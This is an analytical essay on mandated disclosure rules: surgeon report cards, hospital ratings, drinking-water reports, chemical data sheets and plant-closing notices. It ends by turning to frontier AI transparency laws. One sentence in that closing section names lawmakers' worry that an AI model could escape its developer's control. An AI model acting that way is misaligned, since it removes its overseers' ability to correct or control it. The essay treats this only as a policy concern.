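He estimated the profit motive with a model of how patients choose surgeons, based on distance, the surgeon's results and how sick the patient was. He fitted it to the years before and after May 1998, when Pennsylvania put its report online, and calculated how many patients each surgeon stood to gain or lose from the report. The average surgeon performed about 30 operations a quarter. Surgeons who stood to gain patients could expect an average of 2.5 more operations a quarter, and those who stood to lose patients could expect an average of 1.3 fewer.

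Kolstad then related both measures to the change in each surgeon's adjusted death rate between 1994–95 and 2000, and used the results to predict the average fall in that rate with and without each motive.

| Motives included | Predicted fall in the death rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 |
| Profit only | 0.19 |
| New information only | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.64 |

The profit motive lowered the rate by 0.12 percentage points from a starting level of 3.42%, a fall of about 3.5%. New information lowered it by 0.45 points, or about 13%, which is roughly four times as much. The report barely changed how many patients most surgeons could expect, so they had little financial reason to improve. Profit might have had a much larger effect in a market where patients followed the ratings closely, so we can't conclude from the ratio that surgeons care four times as much about doing well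 as about money.

A surgeon who has an unlucky year will look bad and then appear to improve without doing anything. Kolstad allowed for this by including each surgeon's starting death rate, which shrank the extra improvement among surgeons with the worst news from about 2.5 points to about 0.6. Chance could therefore explain much of the raw change but probably not all of it. He also tested whether improvement later attracted patients, and found that surgeons who improved had no more patients in 2003 than others.

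It is less certain that surgeons learned something new from the 1998 report. Kolstad treats it as the first that surgeons widely saw, because experts told him that the earlier ones had limited circulation. But Wang and colleagues write that Pennsylvania sent its earlier reports to hospitals and surgeons. If surgeons had read those, many already had a good idea of how they compared, and something other than new information must explain part of the improvement.

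Kolstad also uses "intrinsic" for every reward other than money, so his estimate includes both surgeons' private satisfaction in saving more patients and their wish to look good to colleagues who read the report. He found that surgeons improved more when the report placed them further from the best or worst surgeon at their own hospital, which suggests that comparison with close colleagues matters. This finding does not show whether surgeons cared what those colleagues thought.

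### Disclosers who change more than their users

Similar patterns appear outside medicine. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman argue in *Disclosure* (2014) that disclosure often changes the firms that provide information but hardly affects the people who receive it. They call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart.

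One of their examples is calorie labeling, which most studies find has little or no effect on what diners order. A comparison of nine fast-food chains found that restaurants in areas with labeling laws nevertheless added more healthy main dishes than restaurants elsewhere. The average calorie content of their main dishes did not fall relative to the other chains, apparently because the highest-calorie dishes gained calories. In Fung and colleagues' terms, the labels had an effect but were not clearly effective. Energy labels on appliances are a better example. Buyers responded weakly, but European manufacturers improved their products so much that regulators had to add grades above A.

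Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that sellers overestimate how closely the public is watching, as people tend to do in everyday life, or feel guilty about what they must reveal. They do not test this explanation. They also ask whether the effect will last once sellers realize how few customers pay attention. Guilt could still motivate a firm at that point, but a firm that had only overestimated public attention should lose interest.

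### Sicker patients and the published death rate

Surgeons can also improve their published results by operating on healthier patients. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients whose records look alike, but 900 have a 2% risk of dying in surgery and 100 have a 12% risk. If it operates on all of them, it can expect 30 deaths, a rate of 3%. If its surgeons turn away half of the riskier group, it can expect 24 deaths among 950 patients, or about 2.5%. Risk adjustment does not correct for this, because the two groups have similar records. The published rate falls although no operation has become safer, and the 50 patients who went without surgery are not counted in it.

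In a 1995 survey of Pennsylvania doctors, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for such patients. Dranove and colleagues looked for the consequences in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994, comparing trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. They measured how ill patients were by the hospital care they had received in the previous year.

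Bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, but heart-attack patients did not. Hospitals have little control over which heart-attack patients they admit, because a heart attack is an emergency, so the difference suggests that doctors were choosing healthier patients for bypass surgery.

Dranove and colleagues therefore followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. The share who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, but all of the increase was among healthier patients. Among sicker patients, defined as those who had been in the hospital the year before, the share who had angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery from inside, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points from 8.8%. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two points, from 9.4%. One version of the analysis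 also found more deaths among them, but another did not.

When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, as most earlier studies had done, the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. The report cards therefore looked like a success if one ignored patients who might have needed surgery but didn't have it, and a failure once those patients were included. One benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Overall, Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done harm in the short run.

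Later evidence from Pennsylvania is more reassuring. Kolstad found that surgeons who received the worst news from their report cards treated 12% to 26% fewer patients with conditions that the risk adjustment left out, such as diabetes. But these conditions had little effect on the risk of death, and avoiding patients who had them could explain only about 5% of those surgeons' improvement. His test would miss selection that all surgeons practiced equally. Wang and colleagues found that poorly rated surgeons lost severely ill and healthier patients at similar rates, which does not suggest that sicker patients in particular lost access.

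These studies cover later years than Dranove and colleagues did, when surgeons and the state had more experience with the reports, so both results may be correct. The harm is also less certain than its size suggests, because only two states had such report cards and the estimates include the effects of anything else that changed heart care there. Dranove and colleagues still found the shift toward healthier patients when they compared the two states with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. They warned that their data covered at most the first four years of the report cards and that long-run benefits might be large.

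### Insurers and the national ratings

In 2005 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, launched a website called Hospital Compare. At first it reported whether hospitals followed recommended practices, such as giving aspirin to heart-attack patients. In 2008 it added death rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and labeled each hospital's rates as better than, no different from or worse than the national rates.

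The site seems to have done little for patients directly. Dor, Encinosa and Carey (2016), in *Do Good Reports Mean Higher Prices?*, cite research finding that the early reports did not reduce deaths from heart attack or pneumonia and had only a minimal effect on deaths from heart failure. They also report that most consumers did not know about hospital ratings or were not interested in them.

Private insurers had more reason than patients to look at the ratings, because they negotiate prices with hospitals every year. Dor and colleagues compared prices in states where the 2008 ratings were new with prices in six states that already required similar reports. They estimated that the ratings lowered the price of bypass surgery by 16% to 19% at hospitals rated average or below. Hospitals rated above average for heart failure received a premium of about 25%, which more than offset the reduction.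 Ratings for heart attacks brought no clear premium.

The "reduction" is relative, because average bypass prices rose in both groups, by 14.5% where the ratings were new and by 24.6% in the six comparison states, which included California, Florida and New York. Anything else that raised heart-surgery prices in those large states would look like an effect of the website. Dor and colleagues found no similar effect on the prices of colon surgery or treatment for intestinal bleeding, so a general rise in hospital prices is a less likely explanation. But about 92% of the bypass patients went to hospitals rated average, so the ratings gave insurers little basis for distinguishing between the hospitals that most patients used.

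If the premium is real, a good rating can earn a hospital money even when no patient reads it. The insurer's role is then similar to that of a community group that contests a bank's merger. The Wisconsin study counted patients, so it would have missed this reward.

Later research from other countries gives a similar picture. *Hospital rating websites play a minor role for uro-oncologic patients* (2023) reports on Germans choosing where to have major cancer surgery. According to *Referring physicians' intention to use hospital report cards for hospital referral purposes* (2023), systematic reviews suggest that public reporting leads hospitals to change policies and staff and to do more improvement work. Benefits to patients are harder to find. In South Korea, more heart-attack patients received treatment to restore blood flow after reporting began, but *Public Reporting on the Quality of Care*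 (2022) found no significant change in deaths. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) suggests that earlier studies may disagree because the public reports differ so much.

### Reputation, pride and the action cycle

Reputation fits within the action cycle, because a manager who fears a bad name is predicting how readers will react. The Wisconsin managers expected people to think less of a badly rated hospital and believed another report was coming. Their improvement work is best understood as an anticipatory response, though they feared losing esteem rather than patients.

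Report cards can also change surgeons' behavior through professional pride, even if nobody else uses them. A surgeon who learns privately that colleagues lose fewer patients may change technique. A mandate can still be necessary to produce comparable figures.

The evidence that reputation motivates improvement is stronger for hospitals. In Wisconsin, hospitals given private reports did much less improvement work than those with public reports, and only slightly more than those with no report. Pride may matter more to individual surgeons, who can see their own results, but Kolstad's estimate cannot separate pride from the wish to impress colleagues.

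A trial could separate the effect of concern for reputation from the effects of pride and learning by randomly assigning surgeons to four groups. The first would receive no report, the second a private report, the third a report that colleagues could also see, and the fourth a public report. Any improvement from private reports over none would measure the combined effect of pride and learning something useful. Any further improvement when colleagues or the public could see the results would measure the effect of concern for reputation.

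The timing of changes would also help identify their cause, because managers can act on an expected reaction as soon as a government announces a rule, but surgeons cannot respond to a comparison until they see it. Researchers could also tell some hospitals how few patients had read their ratings. If those hospitals then cut back their improvement work, they had been responding to an audience they overestimated.

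## Drinking-water reports to customers who cannot switch supplier

An American household cannot switch water utilities without moving, whereas heart patients who ignored the report cards could still have chosen another surgeon. Since 1999, utilities have had to send customers a yearly report on what is in their water, and two studies found that the reports led utilities to break fewer standards.

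The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has regulated contaminants in tap water since the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974. Utilities test their own water and report violations to state regulators. In 1996 Congress amended the act to make utilities report to their customers as well. According to EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2024), this "consumer confidence report" is due by July 1 and must cover the source of the water, the contaminants detected and whether the utility met the national standards.

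The rule applies to about 49,000 utilities that serve residents all year. How a utility delivers its report depends on its size (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*).

| People served | How the utility must deliver the report |
|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | Tell customers that a copy is available on request |
| 501 to 9,999 | Publish it locally, for example in a newspaper |
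| 10,000 to 99,999 | Mail it to customers |
| 100,000 or more | Mail it and post it online |

Since 2013, EPA has let utilities mail customers a link to the report instead of a paper copy.

### The mailing threshold in Massachusetts

In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) followed 517 Massachusetts utilities from 1990 to 2003. They compared utilities required to mail their reports with smaller ones that were not, both before and after 1998, the first year the reports covered.

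Large utilities have more staff and lower treatment costs per household, so they might have reduced violations faster even without mailing reports. But these advantages grow gradually with size, while the duty to mail begins at 10,000 people. Apart from the mailing, a utility serving 11,000 people should therefore closely resemble one serving 9,000. The method allows the change in violations to vary smoothly with size and counts only a sudden break at the threshold as the effect of mailing. If some small utilities mailed their reports voluntarily, the estimate would understate that effect.

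Before 1998, the large utilities averaged about one violation every two years. Bennear and Olmstead report in their summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, that mailing the reports reduced these utilities' total violations by 30% to 44%, to about one every three years or longer. More serious health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

### The national follow-up

Baker and colleagues extended the analysis to 46,900 utilities across the country from 1990 to 2001. They matched each utility that served more than 500 people with a similar one below that threshold, and estimated that having to publish a report reduced health violations by about 33%:

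0.039 fewer violations a year ÷ 0.119 violations a year = 33%

The national and Massachusetts figures look similar but measure different things. The Massachusetts estimate is for mailing a report compared with not mailing it, while the national one is for publishing a report in any form compared with only offering a copy on request. When Baker and colleagues tested the mailing threshold separately, they found no significant effect, but a model that combined all the thresholds showed a small extra benefit from mailing. Online posting showed a benefit in the separate test but none in the combined model.

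The 33% figure is also uncertain. In the unadjusted data, violations fell by 0.023 a year at utilities that had to publish and rose by about 0.016 at the matched small utilities, so roughly two-fifths of the gap came from the increase at small utilities. In one version of the analysis, the effect disappeared when Baker and colleagues left out utilities serving more than 10,000 people. The national data therefore support the view that reporting reduced violations, but do not clearly confirm that mailing the reports caused the reduction.

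Both studies count violations rather than contaminants, and a 2009 EPA review found that federal records of health violations were only 61% accurate. Keiser, Mazumder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Water Works* (2026) by collecting 266 million test results from 48 states. The share of results above current health standards fell by half between 2003 and 2019, and subsidized loans to utilities account for some of the improvement. But the study evaluates the loans rather than the reports, and its data are sparse before 2003, so it cannot show what happened when reporting began.

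### Improvement before the first report

The first reports, which listed violations from 1998, went out in July 1999. In Massachusetts, the *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* gave utilities until October 19, 1999 to deliver them. In the national data, violations were already about as far below their earlier level in 1998 as in each of the next three years, so utilities had apparently made the whole improvement before any customer could read a report.

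This fits an anticipatory response, and Weil and colleagues cite the Massachusetts study as an example of one. The years before 1998 fit it too, since Baker and colleagues found no sign that the larger utilities were already improving faster than the smaller ones in 1996 or 1997, when Congress had passed the law but a violation would not yet have appeared in a report.

It is less clear what the utilities anticipated. Bennear and Olmstead suggested that utilities experienced or expected political pressure from customers. They doubted that utilities had learned anything from the reports, because utilities already had to report violations to the state. Baker and colleagues later favored learning as the explanation. They thought operators already knew about their violations but may have learned how to prevent them. If that learning came from compiling the reports, the timing is hard to explain,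 because no utility had to produce one until 1999. Managers may instead have begun looking for remedies because they knew that customers would soon see the results.

### Extra samples and recorded violations

Utilities could also game their violation records by taking extra samples. Under the Total Coliform Rule of 1989, which covered bacteria that can indicate contamination, a utility that took at least 40 samples a month committed a violation if more than 5% of them tested positive. Suppose a utility takes 50 samples and 3 are positive. That is 6%, a violation. If it takes 10 more samples and all are clean, the share falls to 5% and there is no violation:

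3 ÷ 50 = 6%

3 ÷ 60 = 5%

In *Sampling Out*, Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) looked for utilities taking extra samples to avoid violations, using monthly records from more than 500 Massachusetts utilities from 1993 to 2003. The utilities most likely to avoid a violation by taking extra samples were also the most likely to take them. If utilities had taken only the samples the law required, there would have been a significant number of additional violations.

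This finding casts some doubt on the earlier Massachusetts result, which covers the same state and most of the same years. If utilities took extra samples equally often before and after 1998, the practice cannot explain the fall in violations. But the reports gave utilities a new reason to avoid violations, and the 5% limit applied to larger utilities, which also had to mail their reports. Any increase in extra sampling after 1998 would make the reports look more effective than they were. Baker and colleagues could not check this nationally because they would have needed paper records for every utility, and collecting those for Massachusetts alone had taken a year.

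Baker and colleagues could test for another kind of gaming. Extra chlorine kills bacteria but creates byproducts that may cause cancer, so a utility could avoid an alarming bacteria violation by exposing customers to a less noticeable risk. They found no increase in byproduct violations, but such violations were rare, and before 2002 the rules did not cover the byproducts of some alternative disinfectants.

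EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2013) removed the reason for extra coliform sampling by no longer counting several positive samples in a month as a violation in themselves.

### What customers learn from the reports

Most of the reports are hard to read. Virginia Tech's *What a Water Quality Report tells you?* describes a national sample in which every report failed to convey a main message and reading levels ranged from 11th grade to undergraduate. Readers had to work out for themselves whether their water was safe (Virginia Tech, 2016). The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities' consumer confidence reports* covers 268 reports and finds poor accessibility among utilities of every size and in every region.

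When Trax and Snyder asked customers about a pilot version of the report in 1998, 62% to 86% remembered getting it, but they could not recall most of the important information.

The reports also arrive late. Customers may not learn of a January violation until July of the following year. People do react to faster warnings, which utilities must send separately after some violations. The Journalist's Resource describes a study of North Carolina by Marcus, which found that bottled-water sales rose by 40% when utilities told households about a less severe violation within a day. Later notices had no effect on sales. *Water Quality Violations and Avoidance Behavior*, by Graff Zivin, Neidell and Schlenker, found that bottled-water sales at a national grocery chain rose by 22% after violations involving microorganisms and by 17% after violations involving elements and chemicals.

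Households can protect themselves by buying bottled water, but the utility loses few sales. Baker and colleagues estimate that drinking accounts for about 3% of household water use, so a utility would keep about 97% of its household sales even if every customer stopped drinking from the tap.

Some officials hope the reports will reassure people. In *EPA 2027 Consumer Confidence Report Rule Revisions*, MassDEP, the Massachusetts environmental regulator, hopes that customers will realize how strict the standards are and know whom to contact if they have a problem. A survey by the American Water Works Association found that people who remembered hearing from their utility, other than through bills, viewed tap water more favorably. But people who already trust their utility may be more likely to remember hearing from it, so the survey doesn't show that the messages reassured them.

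In 2018, Congress ordered EPA to make the reports clearer and more accurate by October 2020. EPA missed the deadline, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. EPA issued the revised rule in May 2024, and utilities must comply from January 1, 2027.

Each report will have to begin with a summary that lists any violations and gives the utility's contact information. Some commenters on the draft objected that highlighting violations would erode consumers' confidence, but EPA kept the requirement. Utilities serving at least 10,000 people will have to send reports twice a year. The second report needs new content only if there has been a violation or a contaminant has exceeded an "action level", according to ASDWA (2024), the association of state drinking-water regulators. Customers of these utilities should therefore learn of some problems sooner.

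The revised rule also requires states to send EPA each year the test results behind the compliance records, including the number of samples utilities took. Researchers could then look for strategic testing nationwide without going through paper files.

### Complaints, votes and officials

Customers who cannot switch supplier can still complain, protest, contact a newspaper or vote. In *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, Kosack and Fung (2014) examined when such actions are likely to work. They studied public services, mostly in developing countries, and distinguished five situations according to whether users can choose a provider and whether the provider or the officials above it are willing to improve. They sorted 16 experiments into these situations.

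| Situation | How information can help | Experiments | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can choose a provider | Users pick a better one | 2 | 2 |
| No choice, but the provider is willing | Users and provider solve problems together | 0 | – |
| No choice, and the provider is unwilling | Users put pressure on the provider | 10 | 6 |
| No choice, and the provider is unwilling, but officials are willing | Officials make the provider improve | 3 | 3 |
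| No choice, and nobody is willing | Users organize to put pressure on officials and the provider | 1 | 0 |

In Uganda, researchers gave communities score cards that compared their local clinic with others. Residents and health workers met to discuss the results and agreed on a plan. A year later, deaths among children under five were 33% lower than in communities without the cards, at a cost of $3 per household. Also in Uganda, newspaper campaigns told communities how much school funding they should have received. Less money went missing, probably because people complained to senior officials about the local officials who were diverting it.

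In India, by contrast, officials used time stamps to identify absent nurses and dock their pay. Attendance improved for a few months, until local administrators undermined the scheme by letting nurses claim more and more "exempt" days.

Kosack and Fung expected success to be less likely further down the table. The experiments with willing officials did better than those that relied on direct pressure, although three cases are too few to show that the expected order is wrong. Willingness is also hard to judge in advance. The Ugandan clinics counted as unwilling, but their staff cooperated once the project began. If researchers can identify a willing provider only after it has improved, the classification is less useful for predicting results than for explaining them afterwards.

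American water customers are probably closest to the situation in which officials are willing to act. State regulators enforce the standards, and about half of utilities are publicly owned, so customers can often take a complaint to an elected official. Campaign groups can act for people who never read the report. NRDC's *EPA's New Rules for Drinking Water Right-to-Know Reporting Are a 'Mixed Bag'* argues that knowing more about contaminants helps people press utilities and government for solutions.

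There is little direct evidence that political pressure changed the utilities' behavior. Baker and colleagues expected such pressure to vary with the people a utility serves, but found no consistent differences by income, race, education or party. They concluded that political pressure was an unlikely explanation. Their test is weak because they had only county averages, and a county can contain dozens of utilities. Managers might also fear a bad headline equally in rich and poor areas. Comparing publicly owned utilities with private ones, or counting complaints before and after each report, would test the idea more directly.

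If utilities improve their water because they expect complaints, the improvement might fade when few customers complain. Fung and colleagues predicted that the reports would lose influence, since utilities gain little from them and no citizen groups were pressing for better water. But Baker and colleagues found that the effect was stable through 2001, a period that covers only the first three rounds of reports. The effect could still last longer, because new treatment equipment or better routines would keep violations down even if managers stopped worrying about their customers.

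## Chemical hazard sheets and plant-closing notices for workers

Workers who learn of a danger at work may find it almost as hard to change jobs as water customers do to change supplier. Two federal rules of the 1980s nevertheless relied on workers to act on what they learned. One required employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals, and the other required 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Fung and colleagues graded the chemical rule "moderately effective" and the notice rule "ineffective".

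### Who had to tell whom

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Hazard Communication Standard in November 1983. GAO's *OSHA Action Needed to Improve Compliance With Hazard Communication Standard* (1991) describes how hazard information passes from a chemical's maker to the people who handle it.

1. The manufacturer or importer decides whether the chemical is hazardous.
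2. If it is, the company labels the container and writes a material safety data sheet on the chemical's properties, dangers and safe handling.
3. The company sends the sheet with its first shipment to each employer that buys the chemical.
4. The employer keeps the sheets where workers can see them and trains workers to handle the chemicals safely.

The rule first covered only manufacturing. OSHA extended it to other industries in 1987, after a federal court ordered it to do so unless it could show this was infeasible. According to OSHA's *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004), the rule covers about 650,000 products and more than 30 million workers. OSHA wanted workers to protect themselves and employers to switch to safer chemicals.

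### What workers could learn from a data sheet

Many of the early sheets contained errors. Kolp, Williams and Burtan had an industrial hygienist and an occupational physician check 150 of them against standard references for *Assessment of the accuracy of material safety data sheets*. First-aid advice was correct on 76% of the sheets, protective equipment and exposure limits each on 47%, and health effects on 37%. Only 11% met the strict test of being accurate in all four areas, but about half were at least partly accurate in all four. OSHA calls the evidence on accuracy anecdotal because nobody has checked a large, representative sample.

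A single error in a data sheet can be fatal. A university researcher working with dimethylmercury wore latex gloves, as the data sheet advised. A few drops went through one glove, and she died ten months later.

OSHA also commissioned a test of whether workers understood the sheets. The 91 participants, all union members in Maryland, answered questions about four sheets that they had in front of them. On average they understood about two-thirds of the health and safety information. They did best with direct instructions, such as what to do in a fire, and had more trouble with technical descriptions of the organs a chemical could damage. Fung and colleagues give a slightly lower average, 60%, from three studies reviewed for OSHA in *Hazard Communication* (Sattler, Lippy and Jordan, 1997).

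Workers did try to use what they understood. In the Maryland study, 80% of those who had received any hazard information said they had changed their behavior. In a study of 160 workers at a large laboratory, three-quarters said the sheets had changed their work habits, although only a third consulted them half the time or more. Both findings rely on workers' own accounts. Fung and colleagues also point out that all the documented effects of training and disclosure came from unionized workplaces. More than 90% of private workplaces had no union to help explain the sheets.

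Workers who understood a sheet could still do little beyond putting on gloves or a mask. Job seekers could not use the sheets to compare employers, because they were available only inside the workplace. Current employees could seldom afford to quit over a solvent, and most had little power to make the employer replace it. In 1987, some members of Congress introduced a bill to supplement the rule, arguing that workers could not act on the information. The bill failed after several attempts.

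### Employers as readers of their suppliers' sheets

Employers could do more with the sheets than their workers could. In GAO's *Employers' Experiences in Complying With the Hazard Communication Standard* (1992), 29% of employers said they had replaced a hazardous chemical with a safer one because of a data sheet. The share was 25% among employers with fewer than 20 workers and 68% among those with 500 or more.

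GAO mailed 1,987 questionnaires to employers in construction, manufacturing and personal services, and received 1,120 usable replies. The 29% has a margin of error of eight points and covers only employers that appeared to comply with the rule. GAO estimated that 52% of all employers did not comply. If none of those had switched chemicals, the share among all employers would be about 14%:

0.29 × 0.48 = 14%

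GAO also asked only whether an employer had ever made such a switch, so a garage that changed one cleaning fluid counted the same as a factory that replaced dozens of chemicals.

The employer is a customer of the chemical manufacturer as well as a discloser, which helps explain the result. Its workers had little means of pressing it to change, but the employer can compare two products before it orders either, and a large company has safety staff who understand the sheets. It therefore meets the conditions for users, even though its workers do not. OSHA reports that many employers routinely compare products this way.

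Employers' reasons for keeping a hazardous chemical support this explanation. In GAO's survey, 41% said no replacement existed and 34% did not know whether one did. Only 3% said they could not tell from the sheet how hazardous the chemical was. By contrast, GAO found that 55% of employers who received data sheets thought all or nearly all of them were too technical for a typical worker.

Some employers may have switched to safer chemicals because they feared lawsuits, since a data sheet on file makes it hard to deny knowing about a danger. GAO surveyed chemical buyers, so its results do not show whether manufacturers developed safer products to win back lost sales. Such a response would have completed an action cycle between businesses, and workers would have benefited from decisions made by their employers and the manufacturers.

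### The standard format

For almost three decades, chemical manufacturers could arrange a data sheet however they liked. They also had reason to make it long, because an injured user could sue a company for failing to warn of a danger. OSHA reported in 2004 that most sheets ran to at least four pages. Half of the large employers in GAO's survey had 250 or more sheets, or at least 1,000 pages at four pages each.

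In 2012 OSHA adopted the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System for classifying and labeling chemicals. Every safety data sheet now has the same 16 sections, with hazards and first aid near the front and toxicology further back. Labels carry standard symbols such as a skull and crossbones, a signal word such as "Danger", and set phrases such as "Fatal if swallowed". A 2024 revision updated the rules for classifying chemicals and labeling small containers but kept the 16 sections.

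The Maryland study gave some reason to expect workers to understand the new sheets better. In it, 18 of the workers also read an International Chemical Safety Card, which summarizes the main facts in standard phrases. Their average score on the card was 6% to 23% higher than the averages for the four data sheets. But the cards are also shorter and simpler than a data sheet, so the result does not show that putting a long document in a standard order would help as much.

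Evidence of improvement is hard to find. Twelve years after the change, Kevin Ho and colleagues (2024) still described many sheets as dense, technical and especially demanding for workers with weaker literacy. A standard format also does not ensure that the contents are correct. A BlueGreen Alliance analysis of more than 650 sheets found inaccurate hazard warnings in 30% of them. The alliance campaigns for stronger warnings, and it selected chemicals with known hazards, so its figure is not comparable with the 11% from the earlier study. However, its sample included chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde, which are so well studied that manufacturers can hardly blame a lack of evidence.

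### Sixty days' notice of a closing

After a wave of plant closings in the mid-1980s, Congress passed the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act in August 1988. It generally applies to employers with at least 100 full-time workers. When job losses at a single site reach certain thresholds, these employers must give 60 days' written notice to the affected workers or their union, and to state and local officials.

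| Event | Full-time workers losing their jobs |
|---|---|
| Closing of a site, or of a unit within it | At least 50 |
| Mass layoff without a closing | At least 50, if they are at least 33% of the site's workforce, or at least 500 in any case |

A layoff of 90 people therefore requires notice at a site with 250 full-time workers (36%) but not at one with 300 (30%). An employer that fails to give notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, but no federal agency enforces the act, so workers have to sue. Federal courts cannot stop a closing under the act.

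In 2001, employers gave notice for only 717 of the 1,974 closings and layoffs that qualified, or 36%, the GAO estimated in an evaluation that Fung and colleagues summarize. The rate was 46% for closings and 26% for layoffs. Only two-thirds of the notices were on time, so about a quarter of the qualifying events had a timely notice. Some of the other employers may have given a different kind of notice or paid workers instead. Employers found the layoff threshold hard to calculate, and courts applied the act inconsistently.

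The act may not have increased the number of warnings. The economists John Addison and McKinley Blackburn compared national surveys of displaced workers from 1988, 1990 and 1992. Both before and after the act took effect in 1989, fewer than 15% of these workers reported formal notice. Informal warnings became less common, and more workers had no warning at all. They doubted that ignorance of the law explained this, because some employers had deliberately stayed too small for the act to apply. The surveys include people the act did not cover, who lost jobs at small firms or in small layoffs, so the low share does not measure compliance.

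Advance notice brought workers a modest benefit. Those who received it were more likely to move straight to a new job, but those who did become unemployed tended to stay unemployed longer than workers who had received no notice. Addison and Blackburn suggest that people search less intensively while still working than after losing their jobs. After they allowed for this, notified and unnotified workers found jobs at similar rates.

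The longer spells do not necessarily mean that notice harmed anyone. Suppose that 20 of 100 workers could find a job within 2 weeks of a closing and the other 80 would need 20 weeks. Without notice, all 100 become unemployed, for an average of 16.4 weeks:

(20 × 2 + 80 × 20) ÷ 100 = 16.4 weeks

In an invented example of 100 workers given notice, the 20 who find jobs fastest do so before the plant closes. The average wait among the 80 who become unemployed rises to 20 weeks, even though nobody waits longer than they would have without notice. This sorting could explain part of the pattern, along with less intensive searching.

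Sixty days is also a short time to find a job for people who have not looked for one in decades. Many workers in industries such as steel, rubber and car manufacturing had spent most of their careers at the company that was closing. They learned from the notice when their jobs would end, but it did not help them find new ones, and they had to search while still working full time. Some might have gained more from the 60 days' pay that an employer owes for failing to give notice, because they could have spent those days looking for work.

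Fung and colleagues report few documented cases in which an employer reversed a closing or mass layoff after learning how workers or the community felt. But the three works they cite date from 1981 to 1987, before the act existed, so those works cannot measure its effect. They do show that earlier warnings and negotiations seldom saved a plant.

The act's terms make a reversal unlikely. By the time a notice goes out, the employer has usually made its decision, and the workers losing their jobs have little leverage. The act also allows a shorter notice if the employer is seeking money or business that could keep the plant open and reasonably believes that an announcement would drive the lender or customer away. Workers may therefore hear nothing when the plant could still be saved.

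A longer notice period would give workers and towns more time, but it would also make the employer reveal its plans earlier, when customers and lenders might still abandon it. Fung and colleagues think the needs of workers and towns conflict so badly with those of employers that almost no notice period could satisfy both sides.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a general case against mandated disclosure in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They mainly criticize rules meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar and complicated decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or agreeing to surgery. These rules work only if lawmakers pick the right facts and firms present them properly. People must also read, understand and use those facts, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that they rarely do.

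In their view, ignoring disclosures is often sensible. There are a great many of them, each takes time to read, and people facing a decision for the first time lack the background to interpret the facts. Simpler wording helps little because the decision is still complicated, and a short summary has to leave things out. People usually want advice more than data. Legislators still keep passing disclosure rules, which cost the government little and provoke little opposition, and they may neglect remedies that would work better.

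One reply is that these rules differ too much in design and setting to be judged together. In 2004 Fung and colleagues thought disclosure could work by itself for restaurant hygiene, needed the backing of other regulation in mortgage lending, and was unlikely to work for plant closings. Another reply is that the most important readers may be professionals. OSHA defends the technical language of data sheets by saying that much of it is for doctors, safety engineers and other specialists, while labels and training are meant to inform workers.

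The evidence on data sheets supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that people don't understand disclosures more strongly than their claim that people don't read them. Two-thirds of the Maryland workers had asked for information about the chemicals they handled. The safety cards suggest that better design could have helped them understand more of it, but it would not have given them another job to go to. This lack of choice is a different problem from the inattention and overload that Ben-Shahar and Schneider emphasize.

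OSHA's defense also depends on training, and almost 80% of the small employers that appeared to comply told GAO they had problems providing it. The reply about professional readers is convincing for large companies, 68% of which had switched at least one chemical, but weaker for small ones, which often have no safety specialist. In GAO's earlier report, 29% of small employers knew little or nothing about the rule.

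The closing notices also disappointed their supporters, but unclear wording had little to do with it. Workers could easily understand that a plant would shut in 60 days, and clearer wording would not have given them more time or given the employer a reason to stay open. Because so many employers gave no notice, the act's small overall effect is weak evidence of how much a warning helps the workers who receive one.

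A direct limit on exposure would protect even workers who don't understand a data sheet. But OSHA says it will never have the resources to set detailed standards for every significant chemical, which is one reason it turned to disclosure.

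## What frontier AI developers disclose and who can act on it

Lawmakers have turned to disclosure for frontier AI partly because, like OSHA, they had no detailed safety standards to impose instead. Frontier AI developers are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers worry about severe risks, including that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks on its own or escape its developer's control.

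The new laws build on two documents that several developers already published voluntarily. A safety framework is a company's statement of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. For example, the company might promise to add safeguards before releasing any model that tests show could help a novice make a biological weapon. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests, results and safeguards.

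### The case for transparency

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found that developers had no common norms for disclosure and that important areas remained opaque. They argued that transparency would advance accountability, competition and public trust, and help consumers and future policymakers make better-informed decisions. They did not think companies' own statements were enough, so they also recommended outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, an approach they summed up as "trust but verify".

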